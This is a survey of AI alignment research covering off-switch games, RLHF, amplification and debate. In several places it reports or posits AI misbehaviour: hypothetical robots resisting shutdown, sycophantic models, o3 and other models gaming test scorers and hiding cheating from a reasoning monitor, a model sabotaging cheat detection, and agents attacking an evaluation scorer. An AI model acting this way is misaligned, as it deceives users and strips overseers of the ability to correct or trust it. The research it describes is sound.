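A robot that is certain of an action's value gains nothing by deferring to a human. If it knows the action is worth +10, it gets 10 whether it acts at once or defers to a perfect human. If the human errs 30% of the time, deferring yields only 7, so the robot acts at once. At that error rate, even an uncertain robot does better by acting at once if the probability that the action is good exceeds 14/17, or about 82%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends this result to several models of human error, showing that when the human is fallible, the robot will leave its off switch alone only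 if it is uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought that a robot should sometimes refuse to defer. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They also showed that designers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

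### After the robot has learned

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the human's wishes only by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Researchers at MIRI developed this into an objection called fully updated deference. In the example above, deferring to the fallible human has an expected value of 1.8. The robot would expect 6 if it could disable its switch, study the human until it knew the action's value, and then choose. If its model of the human is right, the human gets the 6 too. The danger is that the robot could study people thoroughly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

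*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay that includes a short exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, illustrates this with an AI that thinks people want one of three things: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. Its programmers want none of them. When the AI starts making blue paperclips, the programmers run for the off switch, and the AI learns that blue paperclips were wrong. It expects to do better by resisting shutdown, finding out which of the other two options is right, and filling the universe with that.

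Russell replied that an AI could reach this state only if its designers had given people's true preferences a probability of zero at the start. With a broad enough set of initial possibilities, the AI would gradually approach the truth and act cautiously in the meantime. Small errors would also be tolerable, since people might still get 99.9% of the value they could have had. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain, and that it can foresee this point and protect itself in advance. He expected that any learning rule people currently know how to write would end up far from human values.

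The disagreement is over whether an AI could arrive at a wrong model of human preferences that no further evidence would correct. Russell is right that the paperclip story assumes a bad starting point, but nobody knows how to write a good one for a very capable system. If designers get it wrong, they cannot rely on the AI's uncertainty to let them fix the mistake.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already shown how a single programming error can produce such a failure. In his example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus, which would make the AI value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. This is at least 2 whatever θ is, so the faulty AI takes the risky action regardless of its orders.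 In the 5% of cases where the AI is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50. This lowers her expected payoff by 2.5, more than she can gain from the other cases. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty AI has no reason to obey it. If the programmers hard-wire obedience to the command, the human can order the safe action and shut down an AI that does something else, for an expected payoff of 0.9. Even this fails if the AI can avoid the situations in which the command works.

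Carey argued that an off switch is there for the case where everything else has failed, including the programming, in answer to the objection that any method fails if people implement it badly. His argument seems decisive against relying on uncertainty alone, but weaker against using uncertainty alongside a separate shutdown mechanism. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether disobedience of this kind is a bug, as Carey held, or a feature, as Milli and colleagues had argued in 2017. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving the agent safety rewards that are separate from its estimate of what people want and take absolute priority over the reward for its task, though designers would still have to specify the safety rewards correctly.

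Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, left the robot's model intact and changed the rules of the game. With 100 rounds instead of one, a robot told to shut down after its first proposal learns that the proposal was bad, but stays on because it has 99 rounds left to try something else. Adding a third answer, "wait", restores obedience, since the human can then save "off" for cases where no other proposal is worth hearing. Long plans are also harder for people to judge, which gives the robot more reason to discount their answers. Asking about one small step at a time would help, but a household robot that needs approval before touching each mug is practically useless. Once questions carry a penalty, the best robot sometimes acts without asking.

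In most of these cases, the disobedient robot paused or looked for more information instead of carrying out the action the human had vetoed. Freedman and Gleave took this as a sign that corrigibility may fail gracefully, and suggested treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. Their games are very simple, so this is weak evidence about how a capable system would behave.

### When the robot knows things the human does not

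The original off-switch game gives the human all the information that the robot has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

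| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the user refuses on the old system, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approves on the new one, where it is worth 2 on average. The expected value is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. A perfectly loyal assistant with a perfectly rational user should therefore sometimes act without asking her.

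Letting the assistant say which code it has solves this example. The user then approves only matching code, for an expected value of 2. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can pass on everything it has observed. However, giving the user more but not all of the information, or letting the assistant send her only short messages, can make it optimal for the assistant to defer less. A system that knows far more than its users could presumably tell them only a fraction of what it knows.

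In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues found that a loyal assistant may also have reason to restrict what the human sees. It might do so to signal something only it knows, to learn her preferences from her choices, or to simplify a decision she would otherwise be more likely to get wrong. They call this interference rather than deception because a human who knows the assistant's strategy can still form accurate, though less certain, beliefs, but real users will rarely know that strategy.

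### Building houses in Minecraft

Assistance games are also hard to solve. In general, the computation for two cooperating players with private information can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2016 that CIRL is easier because θ is the only private information. It reduces to a single-agent problem in which the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible goals. That is still too many states for most realistic tasks, and the reduction no longer works when the players observe different things. For years researchers mostly studied small grid worlds with about ten possible goals.

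*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) went much further. Its assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft but can't see the blueprint. The building space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, which allows more than 10^400 goals. Both players gain a point when either one correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point when either does so incorrectly.

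An assistant first trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the house's blueprint and the human's next move, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to plan. With a simulated human, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's block placements and removals from 200 to 158. The best PPO version built about 7%.

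Laidlaw and colleagues also trained assistants with methods like those companies use to train language models. One predicted what the human would do next, and another then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. Neither built more than 3% of the house, compared with 26% for AssistanceZero in the same test. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that after they removed one misplaced block, the assistant removed others like it.

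This is good evidence that an assistant can work under uncertainty about a very large set of goals. The experiments measured helpfulness and did not test whether the assistant would accept being switched off, so they provide no evidence about deference. The goals were also exact blueprints of houses similar to those in training, so the assistant's starting assumptions were about right, the condition Carey and Yudkowsky doubted would hold. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare AssistanceZero with full preference-based training, which they considered hard to apply to this task.

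### Language models and the framework's use

Companies trained language models from human preferences instead, largely because it was much easier. They could train on ratings of single responses, without a model of how people behave over a whole conversation or a method for planning under uncertainty about people's goals. Deep learning also offers no obvious place to insert an instruction such as "maximise what this person wants, which you do not yet know". Russell replied in the 2022 exchange that future systems might combine deep learning with more programmable methods. The leading systems have not done this so far.

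Laidlaw and colleagues sketched how to train a language model through an assistance game. Chat messages would be the actions, one model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions and little to gain from fooling the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar game to decide when an assistant should ask for clarification. To make the test more realistic, the assistant's internal model of the user differs from the simulated user it faces. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) avoids inferring goals. Its coding assistant fills in predictable text and leaves design decisions to the programmer.

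The framework has been more successful as a way to state problems. Emmons and colleagues note that preference-based training can be seen as an algorithm for solving assistance games. On this view, its known faults, such as rewarding work that only looks good to the rater, come from treating the human as a source of scores rather than as a player with limited information. The framework also lets researchers state claims about deference precisely enough to refute them. Carey, Freedman and Gleave, and Garber and colleagues each changed one assumption and calculated what followed.

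But the game takes two difficult things as given: the initial probabilities for θ and a model of how human behaviour depends on it. People often want contradictory things, or do things they don't want to do. In an example from the 2022 essay, someone spends the day writing and deleting the same article, though that is not their goal. A robot has to know how to interpret such behaviour before it can learn from it, and CIRL does not specify how.

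## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot can learn from anything a person does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, narrowed this to comparisons, in which a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and says which is better. The team noted that their setup could count as a special case of CIRL. Researchers now call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and companies later used it to turn language models into chatbots.

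The team wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody can write a reward function. To reward a robot for scrambling an egg, for instance, a designer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings. People can demonstrate some of these tasks, but not how to move a machine with many joints and an inhuman shape. They can still recognise when it moves well. Because an agent may need thousands of hours of experience, more than people can rate, the team trained a second network to predict people's judgements and used its predictions in place of most human ratings.

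Paul Christiano gave a further reason for working on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate a system's actions and train it to take the ones they rate highly. He expected basic versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and because a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to react. He wanted to work on remedies such as iterated amplification, and his colleague Geoffrey Irving favoured debate between AI systems. But before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they were not interested in its deeper flaws. He meant RLHF to remove that objection and make way for work on the remedies, and a popular chatbot was incidental to that purpose.

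### From comparisons to a trained model

For a language model, the method works in three steps:

1. The model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. Engineers train a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r, to predict these choices.
3. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score higher.

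The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two options have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%. With a gap of 1, the probability that the rater prefers the higher-scored option is about 73%, and with a gap of 2 it is about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players predicting who will win. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the gap.

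For language models, researchers added a penalty to the third step. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) the probability under the model it started from. The training then maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and β sets its strength. Suppose the starting model gives response A 90% of the time and response B 10%, and the reward model scores B one point higher. The best trade-off multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, and rescales the results to sum to one. With β at 0.5, B rises to 45%. With β at 0.1, it rises above 99.9%. This is fine if B is better, but if the reward model is wrong about B, a modest scoring error combined with a weak penalty makes the model give B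 nearly every time.

### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

In the 2017 experiments, agents controlled simulated robots and played Atari games without seeing the real score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared clips lasting one or two seconds, taking three to five seconds per answer. Each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, and the feedback covered less than 1% of what the agent did. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks, but results on Atari were more mixed. The team also used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which they had no reward function.

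Reward hacking appeared at once. When the team stopped collecting new comparisons during training, an agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up endless rallies. OpenAI's announcement of the work described another case, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera instead. This looked like a successful grasp to the raters, so they rewarded it.

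Christiano aimed to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but Irving's team completed the first such project, in 2019. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons. Raters preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The team then weakened the penalty. The reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell, until the reward model was ranking summaries in roughly the opposite order from people.

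InstructGPT followed in 2022. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts and ranked sets of four to nine responses to another 33,000. The team first trained GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, to imitate the written answers, then applied RLHF. Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks that called for answers based only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

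RLHF clearly made deployed models more helpful, but the evidence that it made them less harmful was weaker. InstructGPT produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but more when prompted to be toxic, and it did no better on tests of social bias. Getting models to refuse harmful requests took further training on comparisons that Anthropic and others collected for that purpose. RLHF also beat models trained only to imitate good answers, but by less than it beat plain GPT-3, so the comparison with GPT-3 overstates how much RLHF itself contributed.

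### When people reward the wrong answer

By 2023, the companies' best guess at a plan for aligning much more capable systems seemed to be an improved version of RLHF, according to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. Whether that plan can work depends on what happens when raters are wrong. A survey that year by Stephen Casper and colleagues divided RLHF's open problems into those that better engineering might fix and those that cannot be solved within RLHF. The second group included people's inability to judge difficult work, the attempt to fit a whole society's values into one reward function, and the possibility that a model will fail after deployment even if every reward in training was correct.

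Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, comes directly from human preferences. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that five leading assistants were all sycophantic. They also analysed human comparisons of the kind used in training and found that agreement with the user's stated beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. A reward model that accurately predicts these preferences will therefore reward agreeing with the user.

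In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. Users found that it praised bad ideas and encouraged their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within three days. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

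In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues examined the worse possibility that RLHF teaches models to be convincing when they are wrong. They gave people between three and ten minutes to check a model's answers to questions about long texts or its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, people approved more of the answers, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on programming. Without being told to mislead, the models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people would think of. The models were small and the checkers had little time, so the results are weak evidence about how careful experts would do, but time pressure is a fair stand-in for work that is too hard to check.

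RLHF gave researchers a working system for studying the supervision problem. It also gave them a way to train models on better judgements if they could obtain them, but it did not itself improve people's judgements.

### Replacing the human rater

Companies have since replaced many human comparisons with AI judgments and automatic checks. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in December 2022, people still compared responses for helpfulness, but an AI system compared them for harmlessness, following written principles. For mathematics and programming, companies increasingly use automatic checks, such as whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that training with only such checks raised a model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. That model's writing was hard to read and mixed languages. For the finished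 model, DeepSeek brought back reward models based on preferences to cover general helpfulness and harmlessness.

The leading companies don't publish how much each kind of feedback contributes. Human comparisons appear to matter most for tone and open-ended requests, while automatic checks account for much of the progress in reasoning. AI judges cover tasks with no simple test. They are cheap but inherit many of the preferences of the people whose data trained them.

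Models can exploit automatic checks too, even though flattery does not work on them. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a model in training had learned to end a test program early so that the test registered a pass. Researchers caught most of this cheating by having another model read its written reasoning, where it often stated its plan. When they penalised such statements, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. When asked to write a faster program, o3 found the answer that the scoring code had already computed and returned that. It understood that users did not want this, since it answered no all ten times METR asked whether such a plan fitted the user's intentions.

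Anthropic researchers tested in November 2025 whether this habit spreads. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that they knew to be exploitable. Once it had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating in 12% of trials. Ordinary RLHF with chat prompts made it behave well in conversation, but the misbehaviour remained when it worked on tasks as an agent. This is probably the most worrying result for RLHF as a safety method, because a company that tested only conversations would have concluded that the training had worked. (Whether training makes models care about reward itself is a separate dispute, which shard theory takes up.)

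In a related incident in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. They had gone after the scorer instead of the task, but they did so during an evaluation, so this was not reward hacking in training.

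### Did alignment research speed up AI?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, the fastest growth they had seen in a consumer internet application. Christiano published his defence that same month. He argued that RLHF did not matter much to companies' profits at the time, that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have adopted RLHF once it did matter. He also thought that holding AI back would only make later progress faster and more abrupt. He guessed, "wildly" by his own account, that all his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

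Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He compared ChatGPT's effect to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved, that anyone could now use it through a simple chat page, and that the public had not yet noticed how good language models already were. When pressed for numbers, he estimated that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. The gap is small for such a heated dispute, but Habryka worried at least as much about drawing Google and Microsoft into a race.

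The evidence on how much RLHF contributed is mixed. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened users, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as a sign that imitation alone could not produce a viable product. Others answered that earlier models without RLHF had not shown some of Bing's faults, so Microsoft may just have used poor data. Later in 2023, researchers at Meta and elsewhere trained a model called LIMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no RLHF. In 65% of comparisons, people judged its answers at least as good as those of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA started from a different base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, but it supports Christiano's view that good demonstrations could have achieved a lot.

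Christiano's claim that others would have developed RLHF anyway is harder to test. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, replied that markets find such ideas quickly only when many well-informed people compete to find them. Few researchers worked at the frontier before ChatGPT, and they were under little commercial pressure. Habryka added that people who called RLHF inevitable had also claimed credit for doing it. Christiano answered that his team had done it sooner than others would have, which let them start sooner on what came next.

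That answer is coherent, but it means that the benefit and the harm come from the same head start. The benefit depends on researchers having used the time. Christiano weakened his case on this point in the discussion of his essay, where he conceded that he had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on fairly small models and had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work went poorly on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only later. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods that worked better at small scale. He still considered this an argument that the work had achieved less than he hoped, not that it had done harm.

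The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argued that the field had ended up solving the old problem of building a product that people will pay for. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, went further and blamed alignment researchers at all three leading companies. At OpenAI, several of them joined WebGPT, a model that could search the internet, partly because they thought looking things up would make models more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. At DeepMind, Irving helped start the company's first large language model and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. According to Ngo, the people at each company excused their work by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't, but that person would most likely have been another alignment researcher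 who reasoned the same way.

This is a strong argument against the community's reasoning as a whole, but a weaker one against any one member, for whom the excuse may have been true. It also leaves open how soon researchers with no interest in alignment would have done the same work. Ngo also relies on the InstructGPT result, and says the 175-billion-parameter model that lost to the small one had already been fine-tuned on demonstrations. The headline comparison was with GPT-3 without that training, so it cannot separate the effect of RLHF from the effect of imitating good answers.

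In a comment on Ngo's essay, Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defended developing RLHF before debate. If researchers had skipped RLHF and debate had seemed to succeed, they could not have told whether the debating helped or only the human labels. He also thought that alignment progress was bound to help companies sell AI, since many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, and he asked for a proper account of the benefits. Ngo replied that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. He is not confident that faster progress was bad for the world. He objects that people who set out to advance alignment ahead of capabilities did the opposite, and he thinks they should not be trusted with power until they admit it. But because Ngo declines to estimate the harms and benefits, he cannot easily show that those who did estimate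 them were fooling themselves.

Another commenter pointed out to Ngo that Yudkowsky, a critic of this style of research, had praised the 2020 summarisation paper. Yudkowsky explained that he had been happy to see a team realise in advance that its method would break under too much optimisation, and then measure how much it could withstand. Ngo called this surprising and useful evidence, and it moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time and looks bad only in hindsight.

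## Iterated amplification and debate

Training on human comparisons stops working when people can no longer tell which of two answers is better. In 2018 Christiano and Irving, both then at OpenAI, proposed two remedies. Iterated amplification gives a person AI helpers so she can answer questions she could not answer alone. Debate has two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Both aim to let people supervise systems that outperform them, by having AI do much of the checking while a person makes the final judgment.

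### The amplification loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described a cycle:

1. A person receives a question, thinks of useful subquestions, and puts them to copies of the current model. She combines the replies into an answer.
2. Engineers train the model to produce that answer directly, without the intermediate steps.
3. The person takes new questions, with the improved model as her helper.

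At first the model answers at random, so the person works alone and the model learns only simple answers. She can then use it to help answer slightly harder questions, which it learns to answer in turn. For example, to compare two designs for a public transit system, she might ask the model about the cost, usefulness and risks of each. Weighing these takes value judgements, which the model is supposed to learn along with the skills.

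*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person who answers questions with access to a model M. If the imitation were perfect, repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M) should approach what Christiano called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". HCH is an imaginary tree of people in which the person at the top can put questions to copies of herself, who can question further copies, and so on. If everyone asks ten questions, a tree with three levels below the top contains 1,111 people, and one with ten levels contains over 11 billion. Nobody would ever run such a tree, but proponents hope that a model could approximate its answers with modest resources, and that people could trust those answers because a person understands every step.

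Iterated amplification requires that hard questions break into easier ones. Christiano and colleagues needed to assume only that a person working with several copies of the model does at least slightly better than one copy, however inefficiently. They pointed out that organisations often outperform individuals. Critics replied that production lines and competitive markets divide work well, but that people don't know how to divide problems in general. Aligning an AI this way means splitting every subproblem that comes up, and one that no one can split could ruin the final answer. For instance, a mathematician who spends a year on a problem may develop an understanding that she could not pass on in short notes to colleagues who each have an hour to work on it.

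The 2018 experiments did not test this assumption, because a hand-written program split up the questions. Christiano and colleagues trained a model on five computing problems, including finding the shortest path through a network. In another, the model is given a rule for shuffling up to 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after many shuffles. To find its position after 16 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 8, then where an item in that position goes after 8 more. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the splitting program, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. The researchers acknowledged that the results do not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

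In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried a related method on books. They trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections, then to summarise the summaries until one covered the whole book. About 5% of the results matched the quality of human-written summaries. Books are a favourable case for this method because the order of the text suggests how to divide it.

### Factored cognition with people

Ought, a non-profit research group, tested the assumption on people, without AI. It used the term "factored cognition" for the idea that a group can do complex thinking even if each member sees only a small part of the problem.

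In the main experiment (Ought 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert then argued for the claim using subclaims supported by short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against each step. Other participants judged single steps without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. A claim counted as true only if the judges found every step likely enough.

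Participants who saw only the claims did no better than chance. With two-level arguments, accuracy over 49 claims reached 69%, and 10 of the 11 claims that passed were true. But Ought had seen the data before choosing how to pool the judges' estimates and what threshold a claim had to meet to pass. Two other reasonable choices gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

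In one failure, an expert falsely claimed that a film was about high-school activists and quoted the review calling them "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the clues were scattered through the review, so no short quotation could correct the impression. Ought hoped that larger arguments and rebuttals in the experts' own words would help, but had not tried them.

Ought ended these experiments in late 2019 and built a tool called Elicit, at first for forecasters. The team found that good forecasts depended mostly on the research behind them, so it turned Elicit into a research assistant. In a 2022 question session, Ought said that its approach relied on reasoning steps that people endorse, so it needed users who cared about good reasoning and had real problems to solve. A product also gave faster feedback. Elicit kept some of the original idea. To find out whether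 a study was double-blind, for example, it might check each paragraph separately for mention of a placebo. By 2022, about 10,000 people used Elicit each month. That makes it a successful by-product, but it is little evidence of whether factored cognition can handle hard questions. The researcher Wei Dai later commented on Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, a LessWrong announcement of the film-review study. He called the results inconclusive and asked what had become of the promised follow-ups, but nobody answered him there.

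In *AMA*, a 2021 online question session, Christiano said he had left OpenAI mainly to do more theoretical work. He listed getting a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification among the work he was proudest of. A model trained on enormous amounts of data may know things that no one could work out by splitting questions into smaller ones, and he later studied how to get a model to report them. He still expected the discussion of amplification and debate to be moderately useful for evaluating AI systems if dangerous ones arrived suddenly.

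### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the winner. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither expects to change the judge's mind again.

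The central claim behind debate was that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, training both systems to win should make them honest. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that it was closely related to amplification. The main difference is that in amplification independent copies of the model answer the subquestions, while in debate the answers come from a system trained to win. A debate also follows only one line of argument, so it can be short even when the full set of arguments is enormous.

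Irving and colleagues supported the idea with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program H, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. In the formulas below, q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| What the judge hears | Formula | Problems it can settle |
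|---|---|---|
| Nothing | H(q) | P: those a program can solve in polynomial time |
| One piece of evidence | ∃x H(q, x) | NP: those whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time |
| One statement and one reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, a larger class |
| A long exchange | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE: those a program can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes |

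Suppose the question is how many prime numbers are below 2^100. No judge could count them. Alice gives a total and says how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after 100 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Alice can beat a perfect opponent only if her original total is right.

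The theorem assumes optimal play, which may require debaters with unlimited computing power. It also assumes a judge who never makes a mistake about the final, simple question. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and expected experiments to decide whether debate works with people.

"AI Safety via Debate" reported an experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One debater named the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a neural network judge that could not see the rest of the picture. With six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest debater won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four.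 The rules also prevented debaters from lying about the pixels, and few real arguments rest on evidence that reliable.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests with human debaters and judges. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules but could not fix a problem they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater can often build an argument containing a fatal error that is very hard to find.

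Take a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes. Alice claims that it is prime. She says it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half, and offers to split each half further. Bob knows that she is wrong, because a fast test can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. To say which half is the false one, however, he would have to find a factor, and no ordinary computer can do that in a reasonable time. If he guesses, he has to be right about a thousand times in a row. (Here the judge could run the fast test herself. On harder questions she may have no such test.)

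Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so questioning her won't help. If the judge accepted Bob's unsupported claim that there is an error somewhere, a dishonest Bob could make the same claim about a number that really is prime. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a dishonest strategy that takes little computation can force the honest side to solve an intractable problem. The 2018 theorem avoids this only because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

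Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered a partial answer in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). One debater writes out a complete step-by-step procedure that would settle the question, including any points where it calls for human judgement. The opponent picks out a faulty step, and the judge checks only that one. Because every step is written out, an honest opponent can find the error by redoing the work, even against a liar with exponentially more computing power. This requires a procedure that people could check step by step and that is short enough for an AI to write out. When the human judgements are uncertain, small errors in them must also have little effect on the result. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the length requirement is a serious limit because an AI may reach an answer in a few steps that only it can follow, while the version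 that people could check is far too long to produce.

In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, which doesn't require a complete transcript. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. For the 600-digit number, Bob can say that each half has a 50% chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she cannot reliably say which way his estimates are wrong, and her obfuscated argument fails.

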